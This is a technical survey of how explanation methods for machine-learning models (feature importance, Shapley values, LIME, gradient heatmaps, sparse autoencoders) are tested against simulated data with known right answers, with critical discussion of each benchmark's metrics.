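The default settings are a likely cause. At each split, the forest software considers a number of features equal to the square root of the total, rounded down, which is two when there are four features and one when there are three. Removing any of the four features, even noise, therefore makes the forest split more randomly and probably predict worse. The test correctly detected a difference between two forests, but the difference had little to do with $X_4$. A conditional permutation test on the same scenario gave $X_4$ a p-value of 0.40. Each test ran only once, so estimating how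 often either one gives a false positive would take many repetitions.

Confidence intervals need similar care. In a baseline run with 300 rows, the permutation score of $X_1$ was 6.08. The ordinary 95% interval ran from 5.2 to 7.0, but it was too narrow because the repeated training sets shared many rows. A standard correction widened it to 4.4–7.8. Even the corrected interval excludes the ideal score of 8, because it estimates the score for forests trained on samples of that size, which typically don't learn the full effect of $X_1$.

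Importance scores that must add up to 1 cannot show that no feature is informative. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated 24 datasets with two features and flipped none, a quarter or half of the yes-or-no labels. Flipping half makes the labels random, but in one such dataset, a decision tree with 58% accuracy gave one feature an importance of 0 and the other 1.

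Their results without flipped labels show how correlation affects the forest's own importance scores. When the label depended only on $X_1$, the share of importance given to the irrelevant $X_2$ rose from 0.16 with uncorrelated features to 0.39 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.51 at a correlation of 1. The forest was always perfectly accurate. At a correlation of 1 the features are interchangeable, so an even split is as good as any other.

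Ayad and colleagues mainly compared six methods for explaining single predictions of tree models. They found that LIME and a related local surrogate gave too much credit to irrelevant features, and that Tree Interpreter was the most sensitive to noise. No method matched their ground truth on average. But that ground truth is doubtful, because their formula doubles a feature's true importance when the share of flipped labels rises from a quarter to a half, even though no feature predicts anything when half the labels are flipped. The finding about irrelevant features is more credible, because it also holds in the datasets without flipped labels.

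### Replacing the forest with a simpler model

An analyst can also replace the forest with a more readable model instead of scoring its features. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a small tree, that imitates the forest's predictions. Rule extraction builds a short list of if-then rules from the forest's own splits. Correlated features are a problem here too. If a model computes $x_1$ and the surrogate computes $0.9x_2$, as in the example worked by hand, the surrogate explains 81% of the variance in the model's output while using a feature that the model never uses.

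Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, measured whether a simple model makes the same predictions as a random forest and whether it uses the same variables. They compared 12 methods in 11 simulation settings and on 67 benchmark datasets. In the simulations, they also checked which truly relevant variables and which noise variables each simple model included.

No method was best at everything. For numerical targets, SLIM, a tree with a small additive model in each leaf, was the best overall at imitating the forest and predicting new data. When a plain linear model did about as well, it described linear effects more simply. For classification, inTrees, a rule-extraction method, had the best overall results on the benchmark datasets.

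The ranking changed when the researchers compared which variables the methods used. In the classification simulations, the method that picks the forest's most typical tree came closest to matching the forest's use of variables. Such a tree can be deep and hard to read, and it may contain splits on noise. A related method, which builds a new tree to resemble the whole forest, consistently gave the most compact results. Some methods failed or ran out of time on certain datasets, so their results are less complete.

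## Attributions for single predictions on tabular data

To score attributions for single predictions, a researcher needs the correct value for every feature in every row. Some kinds of simulation make these values fairly easy to calculate.

### Where the exact answers come from

The simplest case is an additive model, which adds up a separate function of each feature. If the model is $g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_p(x_p)$, the interventional Shapley value of feature $i$ is

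$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)],$$

even when the features are correlated. In a linear model, each $g_i$ is just a weight times the feature.

Observational Shapley values take more work. Liu and colleagues can calculate them because they draw the features from distributions such as the multivariate normal. If an analyst knows the features in group $B$ but not those in group $A$, the unknown features still follow a normal distribution, with mean and covariance

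$$\mu_A + \Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}(x_B-\mu_B), \qquad \Sigma_{AA} - \Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}\Sigma_{BA}.$$

For example, suppose the model is $x_1^2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, and both equal 2 in the prediction being explained. The interventional values are 3 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Given $x_2 = 2$, $x_1$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.75, so the expected output is 1.75 and the observational values are 2.625 and 0.375. The paper by Liu and colleagues prints the covariance formula with a plus sign instead of a minus, so code that uses the printed formula would raise the score of $x_2$ to 0.625.

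Models with interactions need another approach, because a term such as $x_2x_3$ belongs to two features. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) add up the explanation's scores for $x_2$ and $x_3$ and compare the sum with the whole term. To put the explanations on a common scale, they add each term's average back to the SHAP scores and multiply each LIME coefficient by the feature's value.

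Exact interventional Shapley values would always pass this test, because Shapley's formula divides each term, minus its average, among the features in that term. So if SHAP software fails the test, its approximations are the cause.

### Correlated features

In 2021, Liu and colleagues used exact observational values to compare several methods on artificial data. Each pair of features had the same correlation, and each experiment had 1,000 training rows, 100 test rows and ten trials. In one experiment, the correlation with the exact values was 0.93 for SHAPR, 0.81 for SHAP, 0.71 for LIME and 0.53 for MAPLE, which fits a local linear model to similar training examples. L2X scored about zero, but this is weak evidence against it because its inventors trained it on a million examples and Liu and colleagues used only 1,000.

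They also created an artificial version of a wine-quality dataset by drawing features from a normal distribution with the real data's covariance. With a decision tree as the model, the methods ranked in the same order, with SHAPR at 0.95, SHAP at 0.83, LIME at 0.75 and MAPLE at 0.69.

Liu and colleagues raised the correlation between features from 0 to 0.99 and recorded the faithfulness metric. With a linear target and independent features, most methods scored above 0.9. Scores generally fell as the correlation rose, and LIME lost as much as 90% of its score at a correlation of 0.99. MAPLE's scores stayed fairly stable on two of the nonlinear targets.

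These drops in score are hard to interpret. The metric is barely sensitive to a feature that has a near-copy, so even a correct description of the model could score worse as the correlation rises.

Two years later, Carmichael and Scheirer found, to their surprise, that SHAP did better than SHAPR. They measured cosine distance, which is 0 when an explanation has the right proportions. For an additive model of Boston house prices, the average distance was 0.001 for SHAP and 0.111 for SHAPR. The two studies defined the right answer differently, which could explain the reversal. In a test based on the model's own terms, the credit that SHAPR moves to correlated features counts as an error.

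### What the methods for neural networks measure

Methods can disagree even when the features are independent. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, group the methods for neural networks by what they try to explain. They illustrate the groups with the target

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon,$$

where $X_2$ averages 2 and $X_3$ is uniform between −1 and 2. If a network learned this function perfectly, the methods would return these scores for a row with $x_2 = 2$ and $x_3 = 1.5$:

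| Method | What the score measures | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with the feature | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | That rate times the feature's value | 2 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Change in output from a value of zero | 2 | 2.25 |
| Integrated gradients, average baseline | Change in output from the feature's average | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley-based methods | Contribution minus the average contribution | 0 | 1.25 |

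Gradient × input gives $x_3$ twice its actual contribution of 2.25, because the slope of $x^2$ is $2x$. LIME and MAPLE can have the same problem in Carmichael and Scheirer's test, which multiplies each method's local slopes by the feature values.

Koenen and Wright trained networks on 12 features with additive effects, 200 times in each setting. For each feature, they correlated the attributions with the true effects over 1,000 test rows. The plain gradient failed, and its correlations were negative for some categorical features. This is expected because a linear effect has the same slope in every row, even though its contribution varies between rows. Integrated gradients with an average baseline and the Shapley-based methods did well throughout.

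Data preparation mattered most for methods that use zero as the baseline. These methods became less accurate and less stable when the researchers left the features unscaled or divided them by their largest absolute value, especially if the effects were nonlinear. Standardising the features largely solved the problem, because it makes each feature's average zero. Users of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a similar method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, can instead set the baseline to the feature averages. For categorical features, giving each category its own column worked better than numbering the categories.

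In another experiment, Koenen and Wright checked whether each row's ten highest-scored features were the ten that mattered, out of 20. This time the gradient was almost perfect for linear and categorical effects. An important feature whose value is near its average, like $x_2$ in the table, contributes almost nothing to that prediction, so other methods may leave it out of the top ten, but its gradient is still 1. With nonlinear effects and large training sets, Shapley-based methods did better than the gradient.

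The correlations in the first experiment don't depend on scale, so a method could exaggerate one feature's attribution tenfold in every row and still score perfectly. Liu and colleagues' score would usually detect this because it compares the features within a row.

### Interactions and cancellations

Carmichael and Scheirer tested interactions, which Koenen and Wright did not include in their study a year later. They generated 2,000 models with varying numbers of features, interactions and irrelevant features. Every method's explanations became less accurate as the models had more features, more interactions and more features per interaction. SHAP did best. LIME seemed to improve with more features only because it had failed to explain many of the harder models.

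SHAP's errors probably grow because the sum it estimates covers more and more subsets of features, so a user could reduce them by drawing more samples. More samples would not remove the errors LIME makes by fitting a straight line to a curved function.

Carmichael and Scheirer checked only the total score for interacting features. In 2025, Lee and colleagues defined a correct score for each feature in their hand-built networks. In one network, the weight on a number $x$ depends on a category $c$. Suppose the weight is 1 when $c = 0$ and 3 when $c = 1$. At $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, the output is 6. Lee and colleagues give all 6 to $x$ and nothing to $c$, because they set $x$ to zero first, and after that $c$ makes no difference. Shapley values with a baseline of zero average over both orders of setting the features to zero, which gives 4 to $x$ and 2 to $c$.

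Both answers add up to 6, so the Shapley values are not wrong, but this test counts the difference as an error. Similarly, if $c$ cancels a contribution of 4 from $x$, the test's correct scores are 4 and −4, while the Shapley values are 2 and −2. A gradient method may return 0 for both, because the cancellation makes the network's output locally flat.

Lee and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 rows in five trials, using both the hand-built networks and networks trained on the same data. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions:

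| Method | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | Cancellation, hand-built | Cancellation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, the first by fitting a weighted linear model and the second by using random orderings of the features. The gap between 0.470 and 0.055 therefore can't come from a difference in what the methods are meant to estimate. The most likely cause is too few samples for 20 features. Every method was almost perfect on a simple weighted sum, the easiest test.

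Another test revealed a discrepancy in Captum, a popular software library. Some features in this network add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9, while the other methods had none. DeepLIFT's inventors recommend a normalisation step when a user explains the raw class scores, but Captum applied it only to the probabilities. The error disappeared when Lee and colleagues followed the original recommendation.

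The test for meaningful zeros, such as a heart rate of zero, is less convincing. Lee and colleagues want a method to give such a feature credit, but their reference value is also zero, so replacing the feature's value changes nothing and its correct score is zero. Several methods scored perfectly on this test, but this does not show that they can give credit to a meaningful zero.

### A benchmark with many irrelevant features

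*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026) compares the methods on networks trained on three classification tasks, each with three classes and 5,000 generated rows of 20 features. Only five features mattered in the linear and sparse nonlinear tasks, and six mattered in the interaction task, mostly through products such as $x_0x_1$. Katakam was mainly testing a new method, also called AGOP-IxG, which multiplies a prediction's gradient by a matrix built from the gradients of all the training rows. This strengthens directions that matter across the dataset and removes weak ones. The method then multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its average.

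These are the average rank correlations with the correct attributions over four random seeds:

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

LIME came close to first on the linear task and last on the other two. This agrees with its results on Lee and colleagues' networks, where it was accurate for a weighted sum but not for interactions.

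The methods also gave a lot of credit to irrelevant features. In the interaction task, these features received 40% of the total credit from AGOP-IxG, 50% from SHAP and 63% from LIME. An even split over all 20 features would have given them 70%.

But some of that credit may be accurate. Katakam added noise to the class scores, which changed some labels, and the networks still reproduced every training label. They had fitted some of the noise, then, probably by using irrelevant features. Katakam scored only correctly classified test rows, but a network can classify a row correctly while using an irrelevant feature. AGOP-IxG suppresses features that matter little across the dataset, so it may match the data-generating process more closely by leaving out part of what the model does.

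The choice of right answer also affects the ranking. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam used gradient × input on the true function as the right answer. Suppose the class score is $x_0x_1 + x_2$, and the features are independent, average zero and all equal 1 in the row being explained. Gradient × input gives each feature a third of the credit, while Shapley values give a quarter to $x_0$, a quarter to $x_1$ and half to $x_2$. A SHAP program that computed Shapley values exactly would therefore still score below the maximum.

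AGOP-IxG took at most about a tenth of a second per test set, compared with 33 seconds for SHAP. When Katakam applied remove-and-retrain to two real datasets, the five methods' scores differed by less than 0.01 on each, and AGOP-IxG came last on one.

### How much depends on the model

Lee and colleagues' trained and hand-built networks give nearly the same outputs on the interaction data, but the error of integrated gradients rose from 0.000 on the hand-built networks to 0.084 on the trained ones. The error of Shapley value sampling hardly changed. The difference probably arises because integrated gradients follows a straight path through impossible points, such as half a category. The data don't determine what a network outputs at those points, so two networks can give the same outputs on every real row and still get different attributions. Shapley value sampling avoids these points because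 it only switches features between their actual values and zero.

Some failures on hand-built networks were rare or mild in trained ones. In a hand-built network that computes a logical OR, gradient × input had an error of 3.29, but in trained networks the error was only 0.07.

Liu and colleagues compared a linear regression, a decision tree and a neural network on a target made of steps. SHAP, SHAPR and LIME had fairly similar faithfulness across the three models, while MAPLE did much worse on the tree. This may be due more to the metric than to MAPLE. On the artificial wine data, also with a decision tree, MAPLE's faithfulness was only 0.03, but its correlation with the exact Shapley values was 0.69.

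LIME's results changed more in Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments on real data. They trained two kinds of additive model, one built from smooth curves and the other from small neural networks. On data about criminal defendants, LIME's average cosine distance was 0.78 for the curves and 0.06 for the networks. MAPLE's was 0.86 and 0.27, and SHAP's was at most 0.001 for both. Carmichael and Scheirer chose each model's terms at random, so the kind of model may not fully explain the difference.

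They also tested whether explanations whose scores add up to nearly the right prediction divide it correctly among the features. The link was strong for some models and weak for others, so an accurate total doesn't guarantee accurate scores for individual features.

### Finding the interactions behind one prediction

A list of single-feature scores can't show a user which features acted together. In *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026) used simulations, first released in December 2025, to test their own method for finding such features. The method looks for features that often appear together on the paths through a forest's trees. It combines how often this happens across the whole forest with how often it happens on the paths that the case being explained follows.

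Vuk and colleagues drew 20 independent features and built the target from one or two rules plus noise. Each rule added 1 to the target when two, three or four particular features were all below a threshold. For each test row where at least one rule applied, they checked whether a method's ten highest-scored interactions included every rule that applied. They covered 48 settings by varying the number and length of the rules, the noise and the sample size.

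TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models that can also score interactions, rarely passed. In 41 of the 48 settings, its top ten contained all the applicable rules in less than 1.4% of rows, and its highest pass rate was 21%. It faced an easier test than Vuk and colleagues' own method, which also had to identify whether each feature's value was low or high. Their method passed in at least 99.9% of rows when there was one rule. With two rules of four features each, its pass rate ranged from 6.5% to 26% with 1,000 training rows, and from 59% to 79% with 10,000.

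A small calculation helps to explain TreeSHAP's failure. Take a single rule with two conditions, each of which holds with probability 0.707, so that the rule applies half the time. If the model has learned the rule perfectly, the Shapley interaction between the two features is

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

If both conditions hold, this equals $1 - 0.707 - 0.707 + 0.5 = 0.086$. If only one holds, it is $0 - 0.707 - 0 + 0.5 = -0.207$, and if neither holds, it is 0.5. The interaction is therefore smallest in size where the rule applies. It can still rank in the top ten in this ideal case, because every spurious interaction scores zero. But a forest trained on noisy data contains many spurious interactions, and some can easily exceed 0.086.

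Again, TreeSHAP measures something different: how the expected prediction changes as features become known. Vuk and colleagues want a list of the rules that apply, and their definition of the right answer closely matches what their own method is designed to find. They prove that with enough data the method finds exactly the applicable rules, but only when the features are independent and no two rules share a feature. They expect the method to do worse when features are correlated.

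## Images with known relevant regions

Even a small image has thousands of pixels, and nobody can say exactly how much importance an explanation should give each one. Image studies therefore use a coarser right answer. The researcher marks a region, called a mask, that should contain everything the model needs, and measures how much of the importance assigned by a heatmap falls inside it. The score means little unless the model uses that region, so researchers put much of their work into making sure it does.

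### Tying the model to a region

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-rendered scenes with three to ten coloured objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers a question about one object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and a mask marks that object as the relevant region. Because the question picks the object, a heatmap can't score well by highlighting whatever stands out most. The masks leave out the grey surface, which carries no information, but they also leave out shadows, which can reveal an object's shape. To check whether this affected the scores, Arras and colleagues looked only at questions about colour, which the network must answer from the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02.

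The network answered 98% of the single-object questions correctly. These are the average shares of importance that fell on the right object, and on any object at all:

| Method | Right object | Any object |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

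LRP passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons in proportion to their contributions. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a late layer, weighted by their gradients, and stretches the result to the size of the image. The resulting map is coarse, so Grad-CAM does worse on small objects. When the researchers kept only large objects, its result on a second score, which measures whether the highest-ranked pixels lie in the mask, rose from 0.17 to 0.55, level with the plain gradient.

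Integrated gradients assigned about a quarter of its attribution to the wrong objects. Some of that attribution may be accurate, since a network may have to rule out the other objects to identify the tiny cyan sphere.

The scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods perform, because Arras and colleagues tuned each method against the masks. For most methods, the best setting squared the pixel scores. If two regions of equal size have pixel scores of 3 and 1, squaring raises the first region's share from 75% to 90%. Tuning mattered a great deal for integrated gradients, which scored only 0.27 with the usual black baseline. A grey background pixel differs greatly from black, so it can receive credit even though it is the same in every scene. Samek, a co-author, is also one of LRP's inventors.

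In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) altered real photographs so that the alteration predicted the label. They took photographs of pairs of similar bird species, kept each label with probability $r$, and flipped it otherwise. They then altered every image in one of the resulting classes, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the birds carry no information about the label, so any model that was reliably better than chance had to be using the alteration.

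This guarantee is stronger than a perfect correlation between the flaw and the label. In an earlier dataset that paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds, Zhou and colleagues found that a model could reach high accuracy from the animal alone or the background alone, so neither was the only right answer. They also point out that a missing watermark is informative. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, a model can recognise the second class from an empty top edge, so the mask must include both places in every image.

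Of the 100 networks trained, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP was the best of the five methods tested on these networks. It placed 69% of its importance inside the relevant regions, which covered 40% of the image on average. A random heatmap would have placed 40% there.

For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built 50 cartoon bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The parts allow 2,592 combinations, so a network rarely needs all five to identify a species. With species drawn at random, the tail, wings and beak alone would identify a bird about 80% of the time. A mask of the whole bird would therefore include parts that the network may ignore. Hesse and colleagues instead measured each part's importance by removing it, although removing one part at a time can miss the importance of two parts when the network can use either in place of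 the other.

They tested 24 combinations of method and network. Most methods found the important parts reasonably well, but all were weak at ranking them by importance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found a similar pattern with their silhouettes of these birds. Integrated gradients matched the distribution of importance better than LIME did (0.38 to 0.29), but LIME was better at separating relevant pixels from random ones (0.93 to 0.51). LIME had divided the picture into segments that followed the bird's outline, so it could leave out the background without identifying which part of the bird mattered.

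### Shapes on noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, wanted backgrounds that resemble real ones more closely, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. In three of their four problems, they mix a shape with a background:

$$x = \alpha \cdot \text{shape} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{background},$$

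where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the shape shows. The problems are:

- **Linear.** One class has a T near the top left, and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative.** The shapes stay in the same places, but they scale the background's values instead of adding to them. The noise averages zero with or without a shape, so a linear classifier can't tell the classes apart.
- **Moving shapes.** The T or L can appear anywhere in the image, rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees.
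- **XOR.** Both shapes appear in every image. In one class they are both bright or both dark, and in the other one is bright and one is dark.

Each problem comes with three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel is independent; the same noise smoothed until nearby pixels are almost equal; and photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The backgrounds have the same distribution in both classes, so only the shape distinguishes the classes. For the linear and multiplicative problems, the mask includes both positions in every image, because an empty corner is as informative as a shape.

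In the XOR problem, no single pixel is associated with the target, so Clark and colleagues also count as important any feature they tied to the target when they constructed the data.

They used 40,000 images per dataset and three architectures: a linear classifier, a multilayer perceptron (in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer) and a convolutional network (which applies the same small filters across the whole image). They used the linear classifier only for the linear problem. They chose $\alpha$ so that average accuracy reached at least 80%, and explained only images that all the models suited to the problem classified correctly.

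They compared sixteen explanation methods using three scores. Precision is the share of the highest-scored pixels that lie in the mask, where the number of pixels counted equals the size of the mask. Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance inside the mask, so it doesn't penalise a model that uses only part of a shape. The earth mover's score measures how far importance would have to travel to reach the mask:

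$$1 - \frac{\text{cost of moving the importance onto the mask}}{\text{largest distance between two pixels}}.$$

This last score can be high even when the explanation is useless. If a small shape sits in the middle of the image, a uniform heatmap scores above 0.7. Clark and colleagues therefore included four baselines that don't use the model: random numbers, the image itself, and two edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters.

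Popular methods often did not do significantly better than the random and edge-detecting baselines. In the moving-shape and XOR problems with smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of them. Smoothing the noise lowered the methods' scores in most settings, and results varied so much that Clark and colleagues declined to name a best method. PatternNet, which extends Pattern's covariance approach to neural networks, did well on the linear and XOR problems but worse when the shapes moved, because a single pixel then reveals little about the class.

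### Why the background changes the ranking

Smoothing the noise changes what the models learn. In the linear problem with white noise, the models were right 88 to 90% of the time, close to the maximum of about 92% possible with those settings. With smoothed noise, they were right practically every time, even though the shape was a third weaker. Adjacent pixels in the smoothed noise have a correlation of about 0.998, so a model can cancel almost all the noise by comparing the shape with its surroundings. The models can't have just added up the shape's pixels, because that would have given an accuracy of only about 53%.

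The surrounding pixels thus become suppressor variables. Methods that reflect the model's weights assign importance to these pixels and score lower as a result, while methods based on covariance can leave them out. With white noise, the background can't be used to cancel noise in the relevant region, so a good linear model gives it little weight and the two kinds of method differ less.

Smoothing also makes the edge detector's job much easier. The Laplace filter compares each pixel with its four neighbours, so it responds strongly to white noise and hardly at all to smooth noise. A rough calculation from the settings in Clark and colleagues gives these values, in units of the background's standard deviation:

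| Problem and background | Brightness of shape | Response to shape's edge | Typical response to background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shapes, white noise | 11 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Moving shapes, smoothed noise | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.014 |
| XOR, smoothed noise | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| Linear, smoothed noise | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.014 |

The edge stands out from the background only in the second and third rows, the two settings where the filter beat nearly everything, so the filter's success there is partly due to how the researchers made the images. Clark and colleagues advise taking the moving-shape results "with a pinch of salt", because the networks needed unusually conspicuous shapes to solve that problem. Even so, an explanation method has access to a network that solves the task, so it should locate the shape at least as well as a filter that uses no information about the task.

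### Heatmaps that follow whatever stands out

An edge detector can also pass a test with a planted signal if the signal has sharp edges. In *Feature salience*, members of the same group tested whether attribution methods share this weakness. They trained networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared.

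The first set of networks relied on the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve (AUROC) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the heatmaps for these networks should have given the watermark much more importance than those for the other networks did.

All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three sets of networks, including those trained without watermarks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while the type of training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps also resembled the output of a Laplace filter. When the researchers reversed the brightness scale so that bright pixels had low values, the methods assigned much less importance to the watermark.

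Some of this importance may still be accurate, because the watermark did disturb the outputs of the networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC was 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.87 when half the photographs had a watermark. A benchmark still needs a comparison like this one, in which the visible signal stays the same and only its role in training changes.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (May 2026) hides the signal better by placing small circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. A filter that responds to every edge would highlight most of such a scene. The backgrounds for all six classes come from the same distribution, the test images use scenes that the networks haven't seen, and accuracy was around 99%. The paper concludes that any importance assigned to the background is definitely an error. This is too strong, because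 the smoothed-noise problems show that a model can use a background that carries no information about the class.

The researchers were studying class activation maps (CAMs), the family that includes Grad-CAM, but they mainly used the masks to find out which proxy metrics to trust. One of these, average drop, multiplies the image by the heatmap and records how far the network's confidence falls. A heatmap that is 0.5 almost everywhere merely dims the picture, so it can do very well. A composite metric called ADCC was meant to prevent this by taking the harmonic mean of three parts: a small drop, a compact heatmap, and stability when the method runs again on the masked image. If the dimmed picture causes no drop and the heatmap stays the same, the useless map still gets

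$$\frac{3}{1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1} = 0.75.$$

The researchers replaced average drop with ROAD, which compares the effect of removing the most important pixels first with that of removing the least important first. A map with no useful ranking gets a ROAD score near zero, which pulls the mean down. If ROAD were 0.02, the mean would fall from 0.75 to 0.06. Across ten attribution methods and four networks, the new composite agreed best with the masks. On FunnyBirds it did about as well as ROAD alone. Average drop agreed least with the ground truth on both datasets.

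### The same method on different networks

In the moving-shape problem of Clark and colleagues, explanations of the convolutional network were better than those of the multilayer perceptron, although both networks classified the images well. A convolutional network can reuse what it has learned about a corner or an edge wherever the shape appears. The perceptron has separate weights for every pixel, so it must learn the shape again in each position, and training without regularisation doesn't push its unneeded weights to zero. Its heatmaps may look messy because the calculation itself is. When the shapes stayed in place, as in the multiplicative and XOR problems, the perceptron's explanations were relatively better.

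Clark and colleagues used the same mask for every architecture, so they couldn't tell whether a model was relying on pixels outside the mask or the explanation was poor. Hesse and colleagues measured the importance of the bird's parts separately for each network, which removes much of this ambiguity. The ranking of the methods still changed between networks, with RISE and gradient × input, for example, swapping places. General-purpose methods also consistently scored higher on VGG16, an older convolutional network, than on ResNet-50, a newer one.

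The ranking of methods can change from one network to another, partly because some methods use a network's internal gradients while others use only its outputs. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* applied its composite metric to ImageNet photographs. DeepLIFT, which works through the network's layers, scored 0.54 on the convolutional network VGG11 and 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. KernelSHAP, which uses only outputs, scored 0.25 and 0.18. These are proxy scores without a known right answer, but they show that DeepLIFT can rank well above KernelSHAP on one network and below it on another.

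## Methods that look inside neural networks

Feature attributions and heatmaps connect a model's output to its inputs, while other methods try to describe what happens in between. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and updates it layer by layer. Researchers want to know which concepts the vector encodes, such as "this text is in French", and which parts of the network use them. In this work, a feature is a concept the network represents internally, not a column of the input data.

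Nobody can list the internal features of a real network, because no one chose them. In a simulation, the researcher can construct activation vectors from known features or build a network that implements a known algorithm.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction $\mathbf{f}_j$, the directions overlap, and the vector is a sum in which most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero:

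$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j.$$

For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, measuring the vector along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero then recovers the feature exactly. But if all three are active at equal strength, their vectors add up to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

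A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a longer list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$, called latents, most of which should be zero. Its decoder gives each latent a direction and adds the directions up to produce a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The standard loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1\big],$$

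where the first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises the total size of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Many newer designs limit the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders also require smaller groups of latents to reconstruct the input by themselves.

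The formula for the loss does not include the true features, and the loss can be lower for the wrong ones. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the second is active only when the first is. When both have strength 1, using a latent for each gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. One latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$, so merging them lowers the loss.

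To test whether an autoencoder finds the true features, researchers draw a set of directions to serve as those features. They make each training example by activating a few at random and adding them up. They then train the autoencoder on the sums alone and compare the directions it learns with the originals. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

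### Good reconstruction without the right features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated an average of 20 per sample. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, to match the data. An analyst of a real network could not ensure such a match.

When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

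The other three could reconstruct the data with wrong directions because so many directions were available. Twenty fixed directions would explain about 20% of the variance in 100 dimensions, but an encoder that selects a different 20 out of 3,200 for each input can explain much more.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, with frequencies from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones, so they cover a larger share of activations than these percentages suggest. The most common 43% of features account for about 99% of all activations, and the most common 7–9% account for 50–60%. But someone searching for a rare, dangerous behaviour would still miss it.

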